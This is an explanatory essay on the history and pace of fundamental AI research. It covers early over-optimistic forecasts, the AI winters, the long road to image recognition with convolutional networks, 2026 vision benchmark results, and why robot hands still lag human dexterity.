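# How Long Fundamental AI Research Takes and Why Intuitions About Hard Tasks Mislead

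## What did early AI researchers set out to do, and how soon did they expect it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence when people do them. The field got its name in 1955 and held its founding workshop in 1956. Within about ten years, several of its founders had predicted, in print or on television, that machines would match people at nearly everything by the end of the century. They were wrong about vision, handling objects and everyday common sense, each of which took decades or remains unfinished. Later experts often made the opposite mistake, and fluent language and research mathematics came sooner than many of them expected. These errors in both directions are most of the evidence available on how long fundamental AI research takes.

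The field's founding document, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), outlined a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy, a Dartmouth mathematician who coined the field's name, wrote it with Marvin Minsky, then at Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, who had created the mathematical theory of information. They conjectured that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described so exactly that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals in a summer. The computers of the day might be too small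 and slow, they wrote, but the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.

Seeing and handling things hardly figure among the seven topics they listed. Sensory data come up once, under the heading of abstraction, and hands not at all. Shannon filled the gap in October 1960, in a CBS television film about thinking machines. In the sponsor's press release, American Machine & Foundry Company's *Can Machines Really Think?*, he asks for a machine with sense organs like the eye or ear, a general-purpose computer that learns from experience, and output devices like the human hand. Work was going on "in all of these fronts simultaneously", he said, and progress was rapid. (By 1966 researchers at MIT thought enough of their chances to make computer vision a summer project.)

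The human abilities in this programme include perception, dexterity and common sense. Perception means turning raw sensor signals, such as camera pixels, into knowledge of what is present and where, as when someone glances at a kitchen counter and finds the mug half hidden behind the kettle. Dexterity means handling varied objects skilfully with hands or grippers, including unfamiliar ones, as when someone pulls a key they have never used out of a full coat pocket. Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that humans use without stating it. For example, people expect someone who pours whiskey into a glass to drink from that glass, without having to be told.

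### Hand-written rules and trained networks

For its first decades the field relied mostly on symbolic AI, in which programs reason by applying hand-written rules to symbols that stand for things in the world. The CBS film included a simple example. Douglas Ross and his colleagues at MIT had programmed a computer called the TX-0 to write short Westerns. They gave the program a list of objects (guns, a bottle, a glass, the stolen money) and rules for what a robber and a sheriff could do with them. To make each choice, the program added up weights that the programmers had set and drew a random number. If the sheriff could see the robber, was unwounded and had bullets to spare, he was six times as likely to graze the robber as to hit him, because the programmers had given grazing a weight of 60 and hitting a weight of 10. Ross said he wanted to show that "intelligent behavior is rule-obeying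 behavior".

The program produced dozens of gunfights, at about two minutes each. According to a newspaper cutting in American Machine & Foundry Company's press kit, it also produced one in which the sheriff puts his gun in the robber's holster, pours whiskey into a glass and drinks from the bottle. Presumably nobody had written a rule to prevent this.

Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on data instead of writing rules by hand. A neural network is a stack of simple arithmetic units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. A photograph goes in as a long list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, sums them, applies a simple cut-off and passes the results on, until the last layer outputs a guess such as "mug". A training procedure compares the guess with the right answer, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many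 examples. What the network learns is stored in the weights. Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, dates deep networks to the 1970s but their success to around 2010, when huge collections of data from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods came together.

How long AI work took depends on whether we measure to the end of research, to a demonstration or to deployment. Research is the search for a method that works at all. A demonstration shows a system working under chosen conditions, often only once. The Westerns were a demonstration, since Ross's group spent a month planning and about two weeks cleaning up the program before it gave the results they wanted, and CBS chose which scripts to film. Deployment is regular use by customers under conditions the developer does not choose. A program called R1 reached deployment in the 1980s, when the computer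 maker DEC used it to configure customers' orders. By 1986 it was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of past AI forecasts.

### The predictions of 1958 to 1967

In 1958 the US Navy showed reporters Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a rudimentary ancestor of today's neural networks. The New York Times reported that the Navy had revealed "the embryo of an electronic computer" and expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence". The Navy gave no date. Rosenblatt (1958) also exaggerated. That summer he told readers of the bulletin of his employer, the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, that they were about to witness the birth of a machine for "perceiving, recognizing, and identifying its surroundings without any human training or control".

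In 1957 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who also wrote about economics and management, said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers on AI constantly quote that sentence, usually without its context. Muehlhauser, who went back to the original, points out that Simon was distinguishing what machines could technically do from what it would be economical to have them do. Simon expected people to keep their greatest economic advantage in jobs that require flexible manipulation of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some face-to-face services. The economist Richard Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes another passage from the same essay, where Simon includes general problem-solving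 and the flexible use of senses, hands, and, on rough terrain, legs among people's remaining strengths. Simon had a fair sense of which physical jobs would be automated last, but he was badly wrong about how soon machines would be technically able to do them.

Shannon made his forecast in the same CBS film, *The Thinking Machine*. "I confidently expect that within a matter of 10 or 15 years", he says, the laboratories will produce something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame". CBS scheduled the broadcast for 26 October 1960, so the deadline fell between 1970 and 1975. According to MIT's page on the film, CBS made it for MIT's centennial in 1961, which is probably why Mitchell and others date the remark to that year.

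In 1967, Minsky wrote that "within a generation" few "compartments of intellect" would lie beyond machines, and "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that means the mid-1990s. A more extreme prediction often attributed to him, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 article in Life magazine. Minsky denied having said it, and the article has enough other errors (Alan Turing appears as "Ronald") that the quotation deserves little weight.

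In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and that going from the baby to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage to the cost. Good shrewdly placed nearly all the difficulty in reaching the lizard and the baby, and almost none in reaching genius. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

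Many of their colleagues were more cautious. Patrick Wall, a biologist at MIT, said in the CBS film that he was not at all convinced that machines could think. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50 years. Some of the early enthusiasm had worn off by then, so the survey isn't conclusive evidence of what a typical researcher believed in 1960, but it suggests that the famous quotations came from the more optimistic researchers.

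### Why the forecasts looked reasonable

Programs were already doing things that people go to school to learn. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that Herbert Gelernter's program for proving theorems in plane geometry worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. Allen Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had built a "general problem solver". Shannon said on CBS that checkers programs sometimes beat the men who had designed them. By 1967 Minsky could point to machines that handled abstract mathematical problems as well as numerical ones, and programs for heavy algebraic manipulation were becoming useful to mathematicians. *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Burck, 1964), published in Fortune, called AI research a "formidable new science". A few small groups had got this far in about ten years, so expecting the rest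 to take another twenty did not seem unreasonable.

That reasoning also assumes that the rest was more of the same, as many of the young researchers believed. In a history that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck describe their faith that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human thought and could apply the same principles to everything else. But geometry, algebra and checkers, unlike most of life, have a few fixed rules, answers that are easy to check, and problems that reach the program already written in symbols. Success at them didn't test whether a machine could get from a camera image to the symbols. Shannon partly recognized this, telling the CBS audience that the programs so far were "projects aimed at specific mental tasks", but he still made his forecast.

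### Combinatorial explosion and the AI winters

By the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's AI work, doubted that it was getting the promised results. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, to assess the field. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments from other scientists. Lighthill found respectable though disappointing progress in automating specific jobs and in modelling the brain by computer. He was far harsher about the attempt to build general-purpose robots, which was supposed to unify the field.

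As a mathematician, he singled out one general cause of the trouble, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine the elements of a problem grows very rapidly as the problem gets bigger. Suppose a program plans by trying every possible sequence of actions, with ten actions available at each step. For a plan of $n$ steps, it must check $10^n$ sequences. At a million sequences a second, a five-step plan takes a tenth of a second, a ten-step plan takes nearly three hours, and a twenty-step plan takes about three million years. A computer a thousand times faster could plan only three steps further in the same time. A method can therefore work very well on a small problem and be useless on one a few times larger, which is also why faster machines alone helped so little. The Dartmouth proposers had known that trying every answer in order was inefficient, and had listed a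 theory of the size of calculations among their topics.

Lighthill argued that programs avoided the combinatorial explosion only when programmers built in a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem, such as an estimate of how close each intermediate position was to the goal. DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, did well for that reason. But people had to supply new knowledge for each subject, which weakened the hope of finding general methods.

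Lighthill was most critical of the work on robots. Researchers mostly limited them to settings such as a chessboard or a table top with coloured blocks. Telling apart everyday objects of quite different shapes, even against a plain background, took a discouraging amount of computer time. Lighthill used the
 words "repellingly formidable" for the engineering needed to coordinate eye and hand as well as an octopus can learn to do. Meanwhile, control engineers had built an automatic landing system for large aircraft without using AI, and had convinced the regulator that it would fail less than once in ten million times.

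There are reasons to discount some of Lighthill's conclusions. He had spent two months on the subject. The Royal Society archivist Jon Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, writes that the council seems to have worried about the cost of the American computers that British laboratories wanted, and that it steered Lighthill quite strongly towards what to find. Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, attacked the conclusions, while his colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill. But Lighthill's point about the combinatorial explosion largely repeated what specialists in theorem-proving were themselves emphasising by then.

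Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, and confidence took almost a decade to return. In the United States, the government had already cancelled its funding for machine translation after a critical review in 1966, and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, cut its spending on AI around the time of Lighthill's survey. Many histories call this the first "AI winter", meaning a period when enthusiasm and money for the field collapse together. The name fits Britain but is doubtful for the field as a whole. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, that the research community grew steadily through the 1970s, and another history describes 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

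Few people dispute the winter of the late 1980s. Companies had been buying expert systems, programs like R1 that apply rules supplied by human specialists, and governments had put large sums into Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American Strategic Computing Initiative. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in Communications of the ACM, describes a government-funded bubble whose bursting brought on the "real" AI winter. Mitchell attributes the technical failure to a lack of common sense. The specialists relied on everyday knowledge they were not aware of using, so it never got into the programs, which broke down in situations the rules did not cover. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to keep the term "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

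In 2006 some of the field's founders met to mark fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop. McCarthy, who had hoped for a significant advance in one summer, told the gathering that "AI was harder than we thought".

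## Why did recognising objects in pictures take until 2012?

In *The Summer Vision Project*, a memo dated 7 July 1966, the mathematician Seymour Papert assigned MIT's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". He chose vision partly because the work could be divided among people working separately, and he hoped for "a real landmark" in the field.

The program would take a picture from an electronic camera and divide it into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". It would then describe the shape and surface of each region, and finally name the objects by matching them against a list of known ones. In July the workers would deal with balls, bricks and cylinders that had a single colour or texture on each face and did not overlap, against a plain background. In August they would move on to objects with patterned surfaces, such as a cigarette packet or a battery,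 and then to tools and cups.

Gerald Sussman ran the meetings and had to find regions of even colour and trace their outlines. Speciner and Gosper were responsible for colour and texture, and White, Geffner and Simpson for curves. Henneman and Guzman joined Sussman for the last step, naming the object. Leslie Lamport, who much later won the Turing Award for work on distributed computing, had to keep track of which parts of the picture the program had already examined. In a note on *Summer Vision Programs*, a memo about the code he apparently wrote that summer, Lamport says he does not remember the document and that it is "of no technical interest".

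People often retell this as the summer when MIT tried to solve vision. Papert promised less than that, but a program that could name tools and cups by the end of August was still decades away. More than four years later, Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, still gave the Vision Project a section of its own. (ARPA was the earlier name of DARPA.)

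### The same cup in different numbers

A digital picture is a grid of numbers recording how much light reached each point. Here is a pale cup on a dark table, reduced to forty pixels, where 2 is dark and 8 is bright. The cup is three pixels wide, and the extra 8 on its right is the handle.

$$\begin{bmatrix}2&2&2&2&2&2&2&2\\8&8&8&2&2&2&2&2\\8&8&8&8&2&2&2&2\\8&8&8&2&2&2&2&2\\2&2&2&2&2&2&2&2\end{bmatrix}$$

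Now someone slides the cup two pixels to the right.

$$\begin{bmatrix}2&2&2&2&2&2&2&2\\2&2&8&8&8&2&2&2\\2&2&8&8&8&8&2&2\\2&2&8&8&8&2&2&2\\2&2&2&2&2&2&2&2\end{bmatrix}$$

Pushing the cup changed twelve of the forty numbers, but removing it would have changed only ten. So if a program compared new pictures with the first one number by number, an empty table would count as a closer match than the same cup after a small push.

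Moving the cup is one of the milder changes. If a shadow halves the light, all forty numbers change, the 8s to 4s and the 2s to 1s. If someone turns the handle towards the camera, the 8 on the right disappears. A kettle in front of the cup replaces half of the cup's numbers with its own. In a real photograph all of this happens at once, across millions of pixels, and a mug, a teacup and a paper cup all have to count as cups. The program needs a measurement that stays roughly the same through all these changes but differs for a bowl.

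### Why hand-designed shapes stalled

Papert's plan applied symbolic AI to pictures. The program would find connected regions with constant surface properties, trace each region's boundary, cut the boundary into straight and curved segments, and compare the result with a written description. His example was a cylinder, which has one face with a smooth convex outline and another bounded by two parallel straight lines and two parallel curves.

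That could plausibly work on July's plain blocks. But the first step would fail on the cigarette packet planned for August, because its writing and coloured bands split one face into many regions, none of them shaped like a packet. Papert thought starting from surfaces was original, since other programs started from lines and contours, but those programs ran into much the same trouble. They looked for edges, places where the brightness changes sharply. A shadow produces an edge where no object ends, and a white cup against a white wall produces hardly any edge along its outline. Mistakes in the early steps then carry through to the later ones. A programmer could add rules for shadows and highlights, but there was always another exception, and it's hard to see what description in lines and curves would fit every chair or every dog.

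Hand-designed methods worked for some tasks. Factories used them to inspect parts under fixed lighting, and in the 2000s ordinary digital cameras could find faces, which nearly all have dark eyes above paler cheeks when seen from the front. For harder cases, many researchers had by then settled on designing formulas by hand to summarise the edges in each patch of a picture, then training a statistical program to sort pictures by those summaries. This worked better than written descriptions, but the training could not recover anything the formulas left out.

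### From model neurons to a network that could see

The approach that eventually succeeded dates from 1943, before the field had a name, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first computational model of a nerve cell. Rosenblatt's perceptron was a network of such units that could learn. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, credits Bernard Widrow with the version that became standard in 1960 and is still recognisable in today's networks. But none of this work settled how to arrange the units so that they could recognise a cup when its position changed.

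A good part of the answer came from research on animals. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats, and later of monkeys. Some cells, which they called simple cells, fired when a line or edge at a particular angle appeared at a particular spot in the animal's field of view. Complex cells also responded to a particular angle, but the line could fall anywhere within a somewhat larger area. A complex cell could do this by combining the signals of many simple cells that respond to the same angle at neighbouring spots. Hubel and Wiesel won a Nobel Prize for this work in 1981.

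Kunihiko Fukushima built the same arrangement into an artificial network, with layers of "S-cells" that detected a pattern at one place and "C-cells" that tolerated small shifts. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks traces the idea's first appearance in English to a three-page paper that Fukushima gave at a conference in Tokyo in 1979. Brooks presented his own first international paper at the same conference, and he now describes that paper's approach to recognising objects as "largely discarded".

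Fukushima's network learned to recognise hand-drawn characters, but he had no efficient way to adjust all its layers together towards the right answers. Backpropagation, which other researchers made popular in the mid-1980s, provided one by working backwards from the error in the final answer, layer by layer, to find which way to adjust each weight. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used it to train a network similar to Fukushima's to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. In the 1990s banks used descendants of that network for the narrow task of reading cheques, well over a decade before networks of this kind could recognise objects in ordinary photographs.

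### A convolution by hand

LeCun's network was a convolutional network, which means that it slides small filters across the picture. A filter is a little grid of weights. This one detects places where a bright area on the left gives way to a dark area on the right:

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\end{bmatrix}$$

To apply it, lay it over any three-by-three patch of the picture, multiply each pixel by the weight on top of it, and add up the nine results. Take the patch at the right-hand side of the cup in the first picture, covering rows 2 to 4 and columns 3 to 5:

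$$\begin{bmatrix}8&2&2\\8&8&2\\8&2&2\end{bmatrix}$$

The left column adds $8+8+8=24$, the middle column counts for nothing, and the right column subtracts $2+2+2=6$. The total is 18. On a bare patch of table the same sum gives $6-6=0$. Sliding the filter over all eighteen positions where it fits gives a new, smaller grid, which researchers call a feature map:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&6&12&6&0&0\\0&12&18&6&0&0\\0&6&12&6&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

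And this is the map for the cup after its push:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&6&12&6\\0&0&0&12&18&6\\0&0&0&6&12&6\end{bmatrix}$$

In the second picture, the left side of the cup, where dark changes to bright, produces negative totals. Most current networks set those to zero, and so does this example. The resulting numbers form the same pattern as before, two columns further right. If a shadow halves the light, the peak falls from 18 to 9 but stays in the same place.

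The filter uses the same nine weights at every position, so they are called shared weights. Without sharing, and with every unit connected to every pixel, eighteen units and forty pixels would need 720 weights. For a photograph of a million pixels, a single such unit would need a million. Sharing also makes learning faster, because an edge anywhere in a training picture improves the detector at every position. A network without shared weights would have to learn to detect the right-hand side of a cup separately at each place where a cup might appear.

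Pooling then divides the feature map into blocks and keeps only the largest number in each, which discards some of the detail about position. With three-by-three blocks, the first picture gives 18 and 6, and the second gives 0 and 18. If the cup in the second picture slides one more pixel to the right, the result is still 0 and 18. Pooling therefore removes the effect of small movements, much as Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells do.

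A real network has many filters in each layer, and each later layer's filters slide over the pooled maps from the layer before. A unit in the second layer can combine edges into a corner or a curve. Further up, units cover more of the picture and respond to things like handles, wheels or fur, and the last layer gives a score for each possible label. A person wrote the nine weights in this example, but in a trained network the weights start out random and backpropagation sets them. Networks trained on photographs usually learn edge detectors in their first layer anyway.

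### ImageNet and the 2012 result

LeCun's 1989 design already had all of these parts, and people still argue over whether the long delay that followed was due to a lack of ideas, data or computing power. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs from the web that paid online workers had sorted into thousands of categories. An annual contest began the following year, using 1,000 of the categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, and about 1.2 million training pictures. Programs could make five guesses for each test picture, and the top-5 error was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong.

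In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network with eight layers of weights, which they had trained on two graphics chips. Its top-5 error was about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed summaries of edges. Everyone in the contest used the same pictures, so the gap was hard to dismiss, and within about two years nearly all the leading entrants had switched to convolutional networks. By 2015 the best error was below 4%, while a person who had practised on the categories had an error of about 5%.

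Programs could first name the things in ordinary photographs reasonably well 46 years after Papert's memo and 69 years after the first model neuron. Brooks, who traces the same line of work up to today's language models, says the research took sixty years and recalls that people declared it dead many times.

The contest result only partly supports the usual conclusion that learning beat human design. The winning network contained no rules about lines, shape, shading or how colours look under different lamps, which Brooks says had dominated the study of image understanding. But Brooks also argues that the network didn't rely on learning alone. Engineers arranged the camera's stream of numbers into a grid, so that neighbouring points stayed neighbours. They also chose filters that treat a cat in the lower left the same as a cat at the top, a structure they took from animal brains. I think he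 is right, at least about the networks of 2012. People had stopped trying to tell the program what a cup looks like, which they did not know how to do, but they had built in the knowledge that a cup is still a cup when it moves.

### How well models see in late 2026

Naming the main object in an ordinary photograph is now a solved problem for most purposes. Current AI models are also good at reading documents and charts. In figures that Kimi (2026) published in July with its K3 model, the best system scored 93.5% on a test of questions about scientific charts when it could also write and run code. (Kimi is the model family of the Chinese company Moonshot AI.)

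It's less clear how well AI models do at the kind of seeing that comes before naming. For *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 388 questions in the style of children's textbooks and developmental tests. The tasks include following a line through a tangle and spotting which of several similar shapes fits a gap. They kept text and cultural knowledge out of the pictures as far as they could. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. In January 2026 the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 34.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%.

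| Task | Adults (%) | Best model, January 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden | 100 | 20.5 |
| Finding the same figure among similar ones | 80 | 26.5 |
| Solving a maze | 95 | 30 |
| Matching a 3D object to a view of it | 93.8 | 66.7 |
| Continuing a logical pattern | 100 | 67.9 |

Chen and colleagues also tested children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, twenty of each age, all from one school. The children answered only twenty of the questions, in one 45-minute lesson. On those twenty, most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and the best model scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. This looked like a clear case of Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse.

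In one question that Gemini got wrong, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. In its written reasoning, Gemini described each line's route in words ("goes left", "curves down"), switched lines at a crossing, and sent the cup and the apple core to each other's bins. Chen and colleagues think that models turn pictures into something close to words too early, which loses the exact shapes. In a follow-up, they gave a version of the test to programs that answer by drawing on the picture, which should avoid the need for words. The best of these got 18.3% overall, and none solved a single maze. Those were different programs on a somewhat different set of questions, so the result doesn't refute the explanation, but it suggests that words aren't the whole problem.

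The scores then rose very fast. By July 2026, according to Kimi's table, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% on BabyVision, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi K3 85.7%. Claude Opus rose from 14.2% in January, as version 4.5, to 81.2% as version 4.8. The best model was now within four points of the adults, about half a year after models seemed to lack the basics. It is unclear from these figures whether it has overtaken the six-year-olds, because the children never took the full test.

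Better vision probably doesn't explain the whole rise. In July the models could write and run Python code during the test, so they could enlarge a corner of the picture, measure a distance or trace a line pixel by pixel. On ZeroBench, another hard visual test in the same table, Fable 5 solved 23% of the problems without Python and 46% with it. The table has no BabyVision scores without Python, so we can't tell how much code helped there. Chen and colleagues had also made their questions public in January, and developers may have trained on them or on similar ones. Using code is fine for someone who only needs the right answer, but a robot may not have time to write a program each time it reaches for a cup.

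Other tests leave more room for improvement. Moonshot's own PerceptionBench covers what the company calls "atomic" visual skills, and all five models in the July table scored below 60% on it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 59.7%. The table has no human score, so the test could simply be hard. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), an independent test from November, has 161 questions about scientific images, which most adults would also struggle with. Models can use code and tools to inspect the images, and each attempts every question three times. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 64%. Inspecting the images more did not reliably improve results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost the same, 60% and 59%, although Sonnet used its tools 3.6 times as often, and models often got a question wrong after inspecting the image at length.

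## Why do robot hands still trail human hands?

In 1961, five years before Papert's summer project on vision, Heinrich Ernst wrote a doctoral thesis at MIT, supervised by Shannon, about a mechanical arm and hand that he had connected to the TX-0 computer. The computer controlled the hand as it picked up blocks and stacked them. The work led to industrial robots, and factories have now used computer-controlled arms for about sixty years, but nobody has yet built a robot that can handle whatever it finds in a kitchen drawer.

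Most robot arms end in something much simpler than a hand. The most common design is still the parallel-jaw gripper, which engineers developed in the mid-1960s and which has two straight fingers that slide together and apart. Schunk, a German manufacturer, sells more than 1,000 varieties. Brooks used such grippers at Stanford in the 1970s, and his company Rethink Robotics manufactured them in the 2010s. The only difference he sees between the two is the camera in the newer one.

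A gripper is easy to control because the program only has to choose where to put it and how far to close it. A human hand has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom, or separate ways its joints can bend, according to Newman's essay *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026). If each of 24 had only five settings, the hand could take $5^{24}$ shapes, about 60 million billion, compared with five for a gripper with five settings. Most of those shapes are useless for picking up a given mug, so a program faces the combinatorial explosion again when it searches for one that works. Engineers built many hands with jointed fingers and tried to calculate good grasps from geometry, but the calculation requires the object's shape, weight and slipperiness, which a robot in a kitchen seldom knows.

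Jointed fingers also break, and according to Brooks, nobody has made any that are strong and durable enough for industry. Factories could instead arrange the work so that two fingers were enough, with each part arriving in the same place and facing the same way. Many warehouse robots lift things with suction cups, and shippers have moved towards soft packages that the cups can grab quickly. So robot hands could stay simple partly because people changed the objects to suit them.

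### What fingertips add

The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond only when pressure changes, and others keep firing for as long as the pressure lasts. One type picks up the faint vibration of an object starting to slip, which lets people tighten their grip before they drop it. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and tension, so people also feel how hard they are pushing.

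Roland Johansson, who has studied touch for decades at Umeå University in Sweden, filmed a woman taking a match out of a box and lighting it. It took her seven seconds. Then she tried again with her fingertips anaesthetised. She repeatedly failed to get a match out of the box, failed to pick up one that had fallen on the table, and fumbled with the next one as she tried to turn it the right way round. She eventually lit it, but the task took her about four times as long.

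Brooks treats this film as strong evidence that robots need touch. It shows one person who had just lost a sense she had relied on all her life, so it probably exaggerates how badly a hand that never had that sense would do. The fourfold delay also doesn't rule out a useful robot. Rivière and Denain (2026) point out in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, that a household robot could be five times slower than a person and still be worth having, because it can work while its owner is out. However, the woman could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles, which is more feedback than most robots get.

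Some robot hands now match the human hand in one respect or another. Newman mentions hands with up to 27 degrees of freedom and companies that have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a single fingertip. But these tiny sensors don't survive heavy use, and no hand yet combines human flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability.

### How robots learn by copying people

Many robotics groups have given up calculating grasps and instead train neural networks to copy people. In a common method, an operator moves a copy of the robot's arms by hand, and the real robot mirrors every movement. Some setups use a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers instead. The operator does one short job, such as folding a towel, hundreds of times, while the system records the robot's camera images, its joint positions and the operator's movements.

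In training, the network receives the pictures and joint positions from one moment and predicts what the operator did next. Backpropagation then corrects the network, as it does for a network that labels photographs. After training, the robot works alone, repeatedly taking a picture, predicting the next short stretch of movement and carrying it out.

This works well while the robot stays close to what the operator recorded. If the towel slides somewhere it never went in the recordings, the network has nothing similar to copy, and the robot's next movement may make things worse. More varied demonstrations help, but each one takes both operator and robot time.

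Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, lists other limits. The operator usually can't feel the forces on the robot's wrists or anything its fingers touch, and can do little with the fingers except open and close them. Judging from videos, Holson estimates the precision at one to three centimetres. Folding towels suits these limits because it takes little force and only a pinch, a camera can show whether the grip is good, and a centimetre's error hardly matters. This is probably part of the reason robot videos so often show laundry.

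Developers of language models could start with the text of the web, but there has never been a comparable store of robot movements. *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how videos of the changing world are abundant, while recordings that include the commands a robot would need to carry out the action are scarce. Developers therefore start with networks already trained on other data. A vision-language-action model begins with a network trained on pictures and text, and a world-action model begins with one trained to generate video. Both then learn to output movements.

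Another remedy is to turn films of people into practice material for robots. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, explains one way to do it. Software locates 21 points on each hand in every frame of a video filmed from the person's own viewpoint. It then invents a "virtual finger" between the tips of the index and middle fingers:

$$\text{virtual finger} = 0.7 \times \text{index tip} + 0.3 \times \text{middle tip}$$

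The gripper is centred halfway between this point and the tip of the thumb, and opens as wide as the distance between them. If the index fingertip is 5 cm from the thumb and the middle fingertip is 6 cm away in the same direction, the virtual finger is $0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 6 = 5.3$ cm from the thumb, so the gripper opens 5.3 cm and its centre is 2.65 cm from the thumb. The directions of the thumb and wrist determine how the gripper turns. Other programs erase the person's arm, fill in the background, find a place where a robot's base could stand and still reach everything, and draw the robot into the scene. People move faster than remote-controlled robots, so the team also slows the motion by a factor of up to four.

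The team turned 1,933 hours of human video into 24,808 hours of video that appears to show robots, by drawing the same actions with fifteen pairs of robot arms. This converted video makes up about 65% of the team's 38,100 hours of training data. Only about 11,400 hours are recordings of robots, and more than 3,600 of those come from simulations. The conversion reduces a hand with two dozen degrees of freedom to a position, an angle and one width, and the video doesn't record how hard the person squeezed.

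### Brooks's argument that video is not enough

Companies such as Figure and Tesla hoped to train humanoid robots largely on videos of people at work. In September 2025 Brooks argued that today's humanoid robots would not learn dexterity this way, however much money the companies spent.

Brooks argues that neural networks never learned speech, images or text from truly raw data. They learned to transcribe speech, label pictures and write fluent text from enormous numbers of examples, and did much better once researchers stopped supplying rules about speech sounds or the outlines of objects, so it was natural to conclude that a network needs only raw data and plenty of computing power. But before a speech system learns anything, engineers have typically boosted the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cut the sound into overlapping slices of about 25 thousandths of a second, and measured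 the strength of each frequency band in each slice. Image networks had pixel grids and sliding filters. For a language model, a program first divides text into about 50,000 kinds of "token", which are words or pieces of words such as "ing", and converts each one into a long list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3), so that words people use in similar ways get similar lists.

Engineers could prepare sound, pictures and text because people had long been storing and sending them. Telephone companies, for example, had worked out how far they could compress a voice before listeners stopped understanding it. If a person can follow a compressed call, the signal must still contain what a machine needs to transcribe it. Brooks says that people have no such tradition for touch. Nobody has developed a technology to capture what a fingertip feels, store it, and play it back to someone else.

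Skilled handling depends on touch, as the match film suggests, and a video shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed or what made them tighten. So, Brooks concludes, companies that collect only video are collecting the wrong data. He also suspects that they are teaching the wrong thing. Their networks go straight from what the sensors detect to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away, and he calls the idea that humanoids will do people's manual jobs just as well within decades "pure fantasy thinking". (Brooks's present company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask him why he bothers when humanoids are coming.)

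Engineers did prepare the input in all of his three cases, but that doesn't prove they had to. Since 2020, vision transformers, which have much less built-in knowledge of pictures than convolutional networks, have matched them when trained on enough photographs. Preparing the input well may mainly reduce the amount of data a network needs. In that case, a lack of well-prepared input would still be a serious problem for robots, which have so little data, but more video could make up for at least part of it.

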